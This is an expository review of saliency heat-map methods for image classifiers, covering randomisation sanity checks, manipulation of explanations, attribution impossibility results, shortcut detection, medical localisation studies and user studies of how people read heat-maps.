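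They describe this as confounding, because the task determines both what the network learns and which images researchers test it on. Their remedy is to consider several tasks that could involve the same image:

effect(x) = Σₜ [ S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′) ] × P(t | x)

S(x; M) is the map for image x and network M. Mₜ is a network trained on task t, M′ is a random network, and P(t | x) is the probability of task t given the image. With only the ordinary task, the test reduces to that of Adebayo and colleagues.

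Yona and Greenfeld then designed tasks for which they knew what a correct map should show. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell which pictures were incomplete. Guided backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for the trained and the random network, even on an intact digit. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some digit pictures and trained one network to name the digit and a second to identify the added shape. Both networks were 99% accurate, and the guided backpropagation maps highlighted the object each network was trained to identify.

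They also joined small ImageNet pictures in pairs, such as an espresso and a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label. A ResNet-18 trained on such pairs reached about 77% accuracy. Its guided map highlighted only the espresso, while the maps for a random network and a network not trained on the pairs highlighted both pictures.

The evidence consists of example maps, but these are enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the weights. For ordinary photographs with one object in the middle, however, a viewer still can't tell from the guided map whether the network has learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test is too weak to justify preferring the plain gradient to guided backpropagation. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) makes the more general point that a pass or a failure applies to a particular combination of method,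 network and task.

### Noise scores well, and the lower layers survive

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, noticed that randomisation and masking favour different methods. They took 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three CNNs, and replaced the 30 regions that each map ranked highest with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, although guided backpropagation had done worse than all three under randomisation. (Blurring mostly removes edges and texture, so this masking test may itself favour maps that follow edges.)

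They trace part of the disagreement to the similarity measure. For two maps A and B, SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances within a patch, σ_AB is the covariance and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and C is 0.01, two identical patches give 1, while two unrelated ones give 0.01/2.01, or about 0.005. A method that ignored the network and drew fresh noise each time would therefore get an almost perfect score. Gradients in ReLU networks behave rather like noise, so the plain gradient may owe some of its good result to its speckle.

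Their explanation also involves the order of randomisation. If researchers randomise only the upper layers, the trained filters below still process the photograph, and any area those filters don't respond to can't affect the output. A faithful map should leave such areas dark before and after randomisation. In a VGG-16 with random weights above layer 12, LRP maps still showed the outline of a fish and the fingers holding it, while lake and grass stayed dark.

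Binder and colleagues proved that random weights rarely reverse a large difference in strength between two groups of responses. If one group is ten times as strong as another of the same size, the probability that the weaker group outweighs a positive contribution from the stronger one is at most about 3%. The places where the lower layers respond most strongly will therefore probably still dominate the map after randomisation.

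ResNets also complicate randomisation tests because their skip connections carry signals around a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores remained clearly correlated with the old ones and the LRP maps barely changed. A faithful map should change little if the network still computes much the same thing. This argument is stronger when researchers randomise a single layer than when they randomise the whole network.

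Binder and colleagues don't dispute that maps should depend on the weights, but they recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation changes a map, not to rank methods by how much their maps change. This seems right, since a map can change more because of noise as well as because it depends more closely on the network.

### Two attempts at repair

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposed two new versions of the weight test. One averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before the comparison, which removes much of the speckle. It also randomises the layers from the bottom up, so that no trained filters remain below the randomised ones.

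Averaging made gradient methods look considerably less sensitive to the weights but hardly changed the result for guided backpropagation. However, the largest SSIM gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 for a VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 for a ResNet-18, so speckle seems to explain only a small part of the differences. The averaged maps also differ from what users of the plain gradient see, which includes the speckle.

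The other version drops the comparison of two pictures. It randomises the whole network and measures whether the map has become more disordered:

change = [ H(after) − H(before) ] / H(before), with H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

To compute H, the test sorts the map's values into bins, and pᵢ is the share of pixels in bin i. Randomising the network should make the map less informative, so H should rise. On this test, guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the original result. No method was best on all the networks and datasets. In some settings, LRP, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad ranked slightly below a map of random numbers.

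This version is fast, since it needs only two maps per image, but H does not depend on where the values are. If randomisation moved a bright patch from the dog to the lawn, the test would record no change. The result also depends on the number of bins and, according to Hedström and colleagues, possibly on the size of the objects.

They scored the reliability of the original test and its two new versions by disturbing the images and networks, slightly or severely, and checking whether the results responded as they should. In each of 16 comparisons, at least one new version scored higher than the original, though often by less than the variation between runs. The original scored between 0.52 and 0.69 out of 1, and the best score for either new version was 0.74. The heat-maps from every method they tested changed at least somewhat under randomisation, so all the methods, including guided backpropagation,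 pass the yes-or-no form of the test.

### Feature-activation maps under randomisation

*SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) included top-down randomisation in a comparison of feature-activation maps. The paper's own method, which has two variants, keeps the main spatial patterns of the gradient that Grad-CAM averages away. It was tested alongside eight other methods on a CNN that classifies brain MRI slices by tumour type with 97.9% accuracy.

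The table gives the absolute value of the rank correlation between the maps before and after randomisation. Each value is an average over 60 slices and five sets of random weights. Lower values mean the map changed more.

| Method | Only the final classifier random | Random down to a middle block | Random down to a shallow block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eigen-CAM | 1.000 | 0.539 | 0.387 |
| LayerCAM | 0.920 | 0.553 | 0.575 |
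| Grad-CAM++ | 0.683 | 0.355 | 0.364 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.487 | 0.275 | 0.285 |
| SVD-Grad-CAM | 0.331 | 0.260 | 0.302 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.330 | 0.278 | 0.302 |
| SVD-Fusion CAM, one layer | 0.307 | 0.348 | 0.347 |
| SVD-Fusion CAM, several layers | 0.280 | 0.264 | 0.362 |
| HiResCAM | 0.265 | 0.276 | 0.304 |
| PCG-CAM | 0.244 | 0.315 | 0.309 |

Eigen-CAM's value is 1.000 because it uses only the feature maps, which stay the same when the classifier above them changes. Its map can show what the network's filters respond to strongly, but it can't explain why the network predicted one class rather than another.

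LayerCAM multiplies gradients with the feature maps cell by cell but discards the negative gradients. That may be why its map, like that of guided backpropagation, changes little when the classifier is randomised. LayerCAM's brightest point fell inside the tumour on 30.7% of slices, the highest rate among the eight established methods, compared with 25.4% for HiResCAM and 19.9% for Grad-CAM. So a map that hardly depended on the classifier located tumours better than maps that did depend on it, which is another reason not to treat localisation as evidence of faithfulness.

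Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and the methods with similar figures are too close to rank, because deeper in the network the variation between random draws is larger than the differences between these methods. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues do not rank them either. Values around 0.3 do not prove that the original map partly survived. The coarsest grid has only 64 cells, and the correlation between even unrelated smooth maps will average well above zero when its sign is ignored. XGrad-CAM's result is weak evidence about the method, because its formula assumes that feature maps contain no negative values, and this network's feature maps do contain them.

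### A shift that changes no prediction

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested the opposite requirement, that a map should stay the same when the network's behaviour does. They added a constant to the input data without affecting the model, and many methods then gave misleading maps.

For example, suppose a network with one input computes 3x, so an input of 2 gives a score of 6. If we add 1 to every input and change the network to compute 3x − 3, the same image's input becomes 3, and the score is still 6.

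| Method | Original network | After the shift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gradient | 3 | 3 |
| Gradient times input | 6 | 9 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 0 | 6 | 9 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline shifted from 0 to 1 | 6 | 6 |

Such shifts are ordinary preprocessing, like subtracting the average training image. Kindermans and colleagues argue that a reliable method must respond to a change in the input only as the network does, a requirement they call input invariance. Integrated gradients can meet it in the example if the user shifts the baseline along with the image, but this option isn't available for gradient times input, which has no baseline.

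### The same prediction with a different map

Small changes to the photograph itself can also alter a map. *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) showed that two images can look identical to people and get the same predicted class but very different maps. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) found that nearly invisible changes could make a map resemble a chosen target. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (Heo, Joo and Moon, 2019) retrained the network instead of changing the images, which altered its maps across many images with little loss of accuracy. A heat-map is therefore weak evidence if it comes from someone with a reason to make the network look good.

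The geometric reason is easiest to see with gradients. All the images with a given class score form a surface in the space of possible images, and the gradient at each image is perpendicular to that surface. Where the surface is nearly flat, neighbouring images have nearly the same gradient, but where it bends sharply, a tiny step along it changes the gradient's direction without changing the score.

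For example, let a network's score for two pixels a and b, with brightness from 0 to 1, be

score = a + 0.01 × sin(100b)

The gradient is (1, cos(100b)). At b = 0 it is (1, 1), so both pixels are equally bright on the map. If b rises by 0.0157 and a falls by 0.01, the score stays the same, but the gradient becomes (1, 0) and the second pixel goes dark. The ripple is too small to matter to the prediction, but it determines how bright the second pixel is.

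Smoothing removes the ripple. Averaging the gradient over noisy values of b, with a standard deviation of 0.03, shrinks its second part to about 1% of its size, so the map is close to (1, 0) at both points. This is what SmoothGrad does. Dombrowski and colleagues propose a cheaper way, which replaces each ReLU with a rounded version called softplus:

softplus(x) = log(1 + e^(βx)) / β

A ReLU has a sharp corner at zero, while softplus bends gradually, and a smaller β makes the bend gentler. Dombrowski and colleagues derived an upper limit, proportional to β, on how much the map can change. In their experiments, maps computed with softplus resisted manipulation about as well as SmoothGrad maps and took much less computation. They proved that, for a network with one layer, using softplus is equivalent to SmoothGrad with infinitely many noisy copies of the image.

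If the network still uses ReLUs when it makes predictions, the steadier map describes a smoothed version of the network, as a SmoothGrad map does. In the example, the original network is sensitive to b at b = 0, and the smoothed map hides this. The upper limit also applies only to changes to the image, so it does not limit how much retraining the network can change the map.

Another option is to make the network itself smooth. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) trains networks with a softplus-like activation function and penalises large values of its parameter β. When layers of ordinary softplus are stacked, an input of 0 grows at every layer. With β = 1, it becomes log(n + 1) after n layers, which increases without limit. The paper therefore uses a corrected version called centred softplus.

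Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that smoother replacements for ReLU and max pooling also improved a faithfulness score called infidelity, which compares the output change predicted from a map with the actual change when the image is slightly altered. Gradients predict such changes better when the network's function bends less, so the improvement makes sense. But a network with new activation functions is a different network, so its better maps don't show that the original network's maps are faithful.

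### Passing every test without explaining anything

A heat-map could do very well on all these tests yet contain no information about any prediction. For example, a program could use a network's filter weights to generate a random pattern and lay that same pattern over every photograph. The pattern would change completely if someone randomised the weights or retrained the network on shuffled labels. It would stay the same if someone altered the photograph, or shifted the inputs and adjusted the network's constants to compensate.

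A heat-map method can pass the randomisation test and still produce misleading maps. Grad-CAM passes the original test, but it drew nearly the same blob on every wafer and highlighted animals in a strip of the image that the network could not use. Stability under tiny image changes is no better as evidence. Kokhlikyan and colleagues measured the largest change in integrated-gradients maps under such changes and found it was about the same for a trained Inception network (0.29) as for one with all its layers randomised (0.32).

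Passing these tests also does not establish what the colours mean. The plain gradient passes because it changes with the weights and is unaffected by a constant shift in the input, but in the toy network with the ear, the muzzle and the grass, it coloured only the grass.

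## Finding faults in a network and locating disease with heat-maps

A heat-map can be useful for a particular task even if its colours have no exact meaning. The usual tasks are detecting when a network relies on a shortcut and locating disease in a medical scan. Researchers can check heat-maps against a known answer in both tasks, by planting a shortcut themselves or asking radiologists to outline the disease.

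### The tag on the horse pictures

The best-known success is in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep CNN, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises many small patches of a picture in one long list of numbers. Both recognised horses well. The LRP maps for the CNN highlighted the horse and rider, but those for the Fisher-vector classifier mostly highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag, a small copyright notice that hardly anyone had spotted.

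Lapuschkin and colleagues suspected from the heat-map that the Fisher-vector classifier was relying on the tag, and they confirmed this by editing pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the classifier's "horse" answer but left the CNN's almost unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher-vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

Researchers call such behaviour a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand human language but was actually reading his questioners' faces (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024).

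The classifier that relied on the tag was a Fisher-vector classifier, but the CNN had a shortcut of its own. It accepted only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the borders. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the CNN had learned to treat it as a sign of an aeroplane. Lapuschkin and colleagues had looked through maps for all 20 classes without noticing this, because the pattern stood out only across many maps. They found it with a program that shrinks the LRP maps to a common size, groups similar ones and shows the groups to the user. For horses and the Fisher-vector classifier, the program found four groups: horse and rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, the tag in upright pictures, and the tag in wide ones. Changing the padding strongly affected the CNN's output, which confirmed that it used the shortcut.

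### When nobody suspects the cue

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether heat-maps help users detect a spurious cue they don't already know about. They added a hospital tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. The networks judged bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays or named dog breeds. The researchers classed a network as using the cue if adding it to other images switched the prediction to the cue's class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time.

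The table gives their results for the tag on hand X-rays. The numbers are SSIM scores, and Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate.

| Maps compared | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network that uses the tag, against an ideal map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
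| Normal network, against the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| The two networks, on X-rays without the tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that the maps highlight the tag, which helps someone who already suspects it. The second row shows that the maps also resemble the ideal tag map when the network ignores the tag, so they can easily raise a false alarm. For dog breeds, the plain gradient matched the ideal map slightly better for the normal network (0.76) than for the one that used the tag (0.71). SSIM may exaggerate this resemblance, since a map that is dark nearly everywhere will match a nearly blank target.

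The last row concerns a user who has no images with the tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no warning in this case. Their numbers support this less clearly, because for three of the four methods the two networks' maps were only weakly similar. But a user normally has only one of the two networks, so can't compare their maps. With the blurred background, all the methods did poorly even when the researchers knew about the blur.

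They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how willing they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Without any explanation, the median rating for a network that used a shortcut was 4. With SmoothGrad maps it was 3, whether or not the researchers had warned participants about possible shortcuts. This is a small improvement, but 3 is still only the middle of the scale. The median reached 2 only when participants had the warning and also saw results from TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user defines with examples.

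*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may detect unknown shortcuts after all, and proposes a score for comparing how well different kinds of explanation do this. A good score would show that the explanations contain the information, but the user study suggests that people can still overlook it.

The choice of map also affects which faults people suspect. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, Grad-CAM consistently highlighted the lower lungs and the edges of the heart. Finer gradient maps of the same network also highlighted monitor wires, tubes and written annotations. The study describes these only as possible shortcuts, which is appropriate without a test like the one with the Ferrari.

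### A peak where the marker used to be

Adebayo and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM, but the planted square in Birchfield's textbook suggests that it might do better when the cue is absent. Birchfield's network, trained on 300 small photographs each of cats and automobiles, learned to recognise automobiles by the square in the corner. It was right 98.0% of the time on the marked test set but only 63.0% on pictures without the square. A network trained without squares scored 83.5% and 86.5% on the same two sets.

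Even on pictures without the square, the brightest point of the first network's Grad-CAM map fell in that corner 92% of the time, compared with 56% for the plain gradient. Birchfield concludes that Grad-CAM detects the shortcut more reliably when its trigger isn't visible.

The maps seem useful as an alarm. Someone who saw many of them peak in an empty corner would have good reason to investigate, and would probably notice the pattern sooner with Grad-CAM. The peak is harder to defend as an explanation of a single prediction, since a square that isn't in the picture can't be evidence for "automobile". The network may have treated the missing square as evidence for "cat", or its filters may respond to that corner whatever it contains. The peak rates are consistent with both explanations. The gradient's 56% isn't necessarily a failure either, because the corner need not be the most sensitive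 place in every picture.

A heat-map peak that never moves can also wrongly suggest a shortcut. In the wafer study, Grad-CAM's corner blobs would have led a reviewer to suspect a corner shortcut that the network apparently didn't use. In Birchfield's experiment, the fall in accuracy without the square proves the shortcut, not the heat-map.

The comparison also lacks a figure for the normal network on unmarked pictures. A general Grad-CAM bias towards corners is unlikely, though, because that network's maps never peaked in the corner on marked pictures. The experiment used only one pair of small networks, so it is too limited to rank the two methods.

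### An impossibility theorem

A central question in shortcut detection is whether the network's output would change if certain pixels, such as a watermark on an X-ray, had somewhat different values. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some popular methods can't in general be used to answer it.

The theorem applies to methods that are both complete and linear. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the total change in output from the baseline. Linearity means that when a network's output is a sum of separate functions, one per pixel, each pixel gets the attribution its own function would give it alone. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

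The theorem also assumes a rich class of possible networks. For any behaviour near the image that the user wants to test, the class must contain networks that combine that behaviour with various piecewise linear functions elsewhere. ReLU networks easily meet this condition. Finally, the baseline must lie outside the range of pixel values in question, as black usually does.

A network with a single input pixel is enough to show the problem. If the pixel's value is 0.8 and the baseline is 0, completeness requires the pixel's attribution to equal the network's output at 0.8 minus its output at 0.

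| Network | Output at 0 | Output at 0.8 | Slope near 0.8 | Attribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | −5 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

When a pixel's attribution is 1, the output may stay the same, rise or fall as the pixel gets brighter. Networks B and D behave identically near 0.8, yet their attributions are 1 and 0. Linearity extends the example to full-size images, because a network's output may depend on only one pixel, which must then get the same attribution as in the table.

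Any rule that relies only on the attribution therefore obeys

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the rule's lowest chance of flagging a network that depends on the pixel, and specificity is its lowest chance of not flagging one that doesn't. A coin toss gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches the limit. If a rule flags every network that depends on the pixel at least 70% of the time, it also flags some networks that don't depend on it about 70% of the time or more.

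This is a worst case over all possible networks, and the problem might be rarer in trained ones. Bilodeau and colleagues give some evidence that it also occurs outside the worst case. For a family of simple curves, *axⁿ* − *x* with *a* drawn at random, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time under a suitable baseline. They also trained CNNs on three collections of small images, and found that integrated gradients and SHAP did little better than guessing at predicting the effect of changing single pixels by up to 10% of their range.

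But the theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or LIME, and they did no better on those images, so the experiment doesn't show that completeness and linearity caused the poor results. The experiment also tested single pixels, whereas someone looking for a watermark cares about a whole patch. The theorem does extend to groups of pixels.

The theorem does not cover every case. If the network is a weighted sum, most methods recover its behaviour correctly. The plain gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes, since that is what it measures. A user can also change the pixels and run the network again. If there is a known limit on how steeply the output can change, enough runs give any reliability the user wants. For ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect with over 90% probability whether changes of up to 5% in the pixels can move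 the output by more than 1%, without any false alarms. By the same reasoning, one pixel needs only about five runs, so the number of runs grows very quickly with the number of pixels. Testing a specific suspicion takes far fewer runs, and Lapuschkin and colleagues needed only a picture with the tag and the same picture without it.

Grad-CAM is not complete in general, so the theorem says nothing about it either way.

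### Chest X-rays

Early medical studies measured how well maps overlapped with outlines of disease. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020), Arun, Gaw and colleagues tested eight methods on two large collections of chest X-rays, one for pneumothorax (air around a lung) and one for pneumonia. They scored the maps by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if a map ranks every pixel inside the outline above every pixel outside it.

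| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worst map (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of all training outlines | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best map (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The average outline is the same for every patient and uses neither the network nor the X-ray. Only XRAI significantly outperformed it. But XRAI failed Arun and colleagues' randomisation test, because its maps for a trained network and a fully random one were more alike than its maps for two different X-rays typically were. Arun and colleagues recommend locating disease with a network trained for that task.

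Maps also changed when the researchers trained the same kind of network again. On the pneumothorax X-rays, the SSIM between the maps of two such networks was 0.18 for SmoothGrad and 0.64 for XRAI, compared with 0.98 for two networks trained to outline the disease. When two cues usually occur together, equally good networks may rely on different ones, so even faithful maps can differ. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a related result, that no complete ranking of correlated features can be both faithful and stable.

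A faithful map can also get a low localisation score. Arun and colleagues point out that a chest tube suggests a pneumothorax, because doctors insert one to treat it, and much of the tube may lie outside the outlined area.

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared heat-maps with radiologists at locating disease. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, and a separate group did the same task as a benchmark. Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 was generally the best combination of map and network, but its overlap with the outlines was on average 26.6% worse than the benchmark group's. The gap was largest for findings that were small, complex in shape or present in several places, as one would expect from Grad-CAM's coarse grid, and it was 76.2% for lung lesions. Grad-CAM did better than the benchmark group on two findings.

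The most puzzling result is for medical devices such as tubes and pacemakers. The network detected them almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.969 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), but the brightest point of the map fell on the device in only 35.7% of the X-rays on which the network had correctly found one. The map may have missed the device, or the network may have recognised some other sign that usually accompanies it. Saporta and colleagues say it is difficult to know whether the network or the map is responsible for poor localisation.

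Clinicians can uncover suspicious heat-maps by reviewing them, but such a review measures only plausibility. For *PulmoX-Net*, a recent chest X-ray network, clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps of correct predictions. They rated the maps' plausibility 4.39 out of 5 on average, but saw attention to artefacts in 9% of them.

### Whether the network or the map missed the cancer

Telling the two faults apart takes a second test that doesn't use the map. One can replace the lesion with something like the surrounding tissue and see whether the network's score falls. Combined with the map, this gives four cases:

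| | Map peaks on the lesion | Map peaks elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score falls without the lesion | Map and network agree with the radiologist | The map missed evidence the network used |
| Score doesn't fall | The map may be falsely reassuring | The network may be at fault, and the map may be right |

False reassurance is possible, as Grad-CAM's highlights in the blocked strip showed. The bottom row uses "may" because a second sign of cancer could keep the score high, as the muzzle did when the ear was masked.

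In *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, Jaheen (2026) tested how closely heat-maps located cancers as part of an audit of mammography networks. Dense breast tissue can hide cancers because it looks white on a mammogram, as many cancers do. Jaheen trained three kinds of CNN to tell malignant from benign lesions and made Grad-CAM, integrated-gradients and occlusion maps for 1,345 views with a cancer. The brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell within 5 mm of the cancer in 58% of views of non-dense breasts but only 44% of views of dense ones.

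Chance didn't explain the gap, as a random point would have hit slightly more often in dense breasts. Jaheen also used a second score that allows for the size of the lesion:

lift = log₂ (average brightness inside the lesion / average brightness in the rest of the breast)

A uniform map has a lift of 0 bits whatever the size of the lesion, and each additional bit doubles the ratio of the lesion's share of the map's brightness to its share of the breast. If a lesion covers 2% of the breast and receives 8% of the brightness, the lift is 2 bits. In dense breasts the lift was lower by 0.86 bits for Grad-CAM, 0.62 for integrated gradients and 1.27 for occlusion.

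Much of this came from the kinds of cancer involved. Calcifications, clusters of tiny calcium specks, made up 58.7% of the lesions in dense breasts and 31.8% in the others, and heat-maps scored 1.81 bits lower on them than on solid masses. After Jaheen adjusted for lesion type, size and similar factors, the gaps were 0.15 bits for Grad-CAM and 0.56 for occlusion, while integrated gradients did slightly better in dense breasts. Only occlusion's gap was statistically significant, and it came mainly from one of the three CNNs. When the adjustment was allowed to differ between methods, no gap was significant. But dense tissue may hide masses more than calcifications, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect of density itself. Whatever the cause, patients with dense breasts would receive worse maps.

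Two more controls tested the source of the unadjusted gap. The first was a map of small bright spots that stand out from their surroundings, made without any network. Its lift was 0.44 bits lower in dense breasts, so the images account for part of the gap. All three methods had larger gaps than this, but only occlusion's excess over the control remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The second control replaced the learned weights with random ones, and the gap disappeared, so what the networks learned must also contribute to it.

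The lesion test supports this. Jaheen filled in each cancer from the surrounding tissue, recorded the fall in the network's score, and subtracted the average fall from filling in regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. In dense breasts, the networks relied less on the cancer, though the difference was smaller after adjustment. They were also less accurate in dense breasts, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.755 compared with 0.820.

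Some of the maps that missed a cancer in a dense breast may therefore have correctly shown that the network was relying on something other than the cancer. Jaheen reports reliance only as a group average and doesn't classify each miss, so it is unknown how many were errors in the map. The audit also used digitised film and lesions that radiologists had already found, so it includes no cancers that dense tissue hid completely.

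## Why people find heat-maps unclear, and what user studies measured

Zhang and colleagues complain that heat-maps are "often unintuitive and semantically unclear", which covers several problems. Some come from the network or the method that makes the map. Others come only from how the map is displayed and should be much easier to fix.

### Scattered dots and blurred patches

Gradient maps are often too scattered to read. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) showed plain gradient maps to 65 graduate students with computer vision experience. The students frequently called the maps from an ordinary network "too noisy".

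Feature-activation maps get the opposite complaint, that they are not sharp enough. In a study for SketchXplain, Zhang and colleagues asked ten people without medical training to look for signs of melanoma in photographs of skin. One sign is a ragged border, and a participant found the edge of the heat-map "too blurred" to show the true border of the lesion. When the heat-map partly masked the photograph, the same participant mistook the uneven grey of the mask for uneven colour in the lesion, which is another sign of melanoma.

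### Where but not what

A heat-map can mark the right place without showing what the network detected there. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari, 2023) compared maps for the "big nose" and "pointy nose" outputs of a network that recognises facial attributes. Three kinds of gradient map highlighted the nose and were practically the same for both outputs.

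Yet the two outputs tend to move in opposite directions, which can't be learned by comparing their maps. Cohen and colleagues used an image generator to alter faces so that the "pointy nose" output fell. For each drop of 0.1, the "big nose" output rose by about 0.09 on average.

Heat-maps can't show evidence that has no specific location in the image. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* that contrast, lighting or overall colour may affect a prediction, but a map can't attach them to particular pixels. Missing evidence is also hard to show. If the network fails to recognise a cat, the map for "cat" usually highlights very little, and the viewer doesn't find out what the network would have needed to see.

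### Husky rather than which other dog?

Most maps also leave out the comparison that the viewer has in mind. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the questions "why husky?", "why husky and not shih-tzu?" and "why dog?". Fur texture might separate a husky from a shih-tzu but be irrelevant to why the network classified the image as a dog rather than a cat. A viewer who doesn't know which question the map addresses can easily misread a bright patch of fur.

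The difference is easy to calculate for a map whose values add up to the class score, such as a CAM. Suppose the maps for one photograph have these totals:

| Part of the photograph | Husky | Shih-tzu | Husky minus shih-tzu |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ears | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Fur | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Snow | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Class score | 7 | 3 | 4 |

The ordinary husky map is brightest at the ears, although the ears do not favour "husky" over "shih-tzu". Subtracting the maps also cancels any amount that every class's map has in common. That shared amount made the colours of a CAM partly arbitrary.

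The usual deletion test can't properly check a comparative map because it tracks the probability of only one class, so Elisha and colleagues propose tracking two. For a map of why the network preferred "husky" to "shih-tzu", they black out the brightest 10% of the pixels, then 20%, and so on up to 90%. They then summarise the probability of "shih-tzu" minus that of "husky" over all these steps. A high result means that the network relied on the highlighted pixels to tell the two breeds apart. Blacking out pixels has the problems described earlier, though Elisha and colleagues report the same trends with blur and noise.

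### The same map with a different threshold

Software turns the numbers in a map into colours, and that step can change what the map seems to show. Suppose a map has the value 0.9 on a dog's head, 0.5 on its body and 0.3 on the grass. If the software colours only values above 0.6, it highlights just the head. With a threshold of 0.4 it highlights the whole dog, and with 0.2 the dog and the grass.

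Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, tested display choices on 90 people, either students or online participants with a degree. One group of 30 saw coloured heat-maps, another saw contour lines, and the last saw binary masks, which show everything above a threshold equally. For each of 60 Grad-CAM maps from a ResNet-50, participants saw nine versions with different display settings and picked all those that captured the object well.

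Zhao and colleagues chose maps that fitted the object imperfectly. On average, participants accepted 3.6 of the nine versions when the map extended beyond the object and 2.4 when it missed part of it. For the maps that extended beyond the object, the averages were 4.2 with contours, 3.9 with heat-maps and 2.6 with masks.

People also used the gradations in colour. Zhao and colleagues measured how well a map fitted the object by dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover. For each 0.1 increase in this ratio, participants accepted about 0.8 more versions of a heat-map but only about 0.4 more versions of a mask. For a polar bear, one viewer accepted six heat-map versions, apparently ignoring the dim areas around the bear, while a viewer of the masks accepted three.

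Viewers preferred a higher threshold for maps that covered too much and a lower one for maps that covered too little. These preferences make sense for outlining the object, but a designer who follows them may produce a map that matches the object and not what the network used. The study measured only whether a map seemed to match an object, so its results are evidence about the maps' plausibility, not about whether anyone understood the network.

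### Predicting what the network will answer

People who understand a network should be able to predict its answers to new images. Alqaraawi and colleagues tested this with 64 people who had a technical background. The participants had to predict whether a VGG-16 network that labelled objects in photographs would detect a cat in seven photographs and a horse in seven others. For each photograph, they could study 12 similar ones along with the network's answers. Half of the participants also saw LRP maps for the 12 examples, but nobody saw a map for the photograph whose answer they had to predict.

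Participants with heat-maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without (p = 0.045), a gain of less than one extra correct answer in 14. Having maps explained about 6% of the variation in scores and made no difference to how confident participants felt. Showing the network's class scores had no significant effect.

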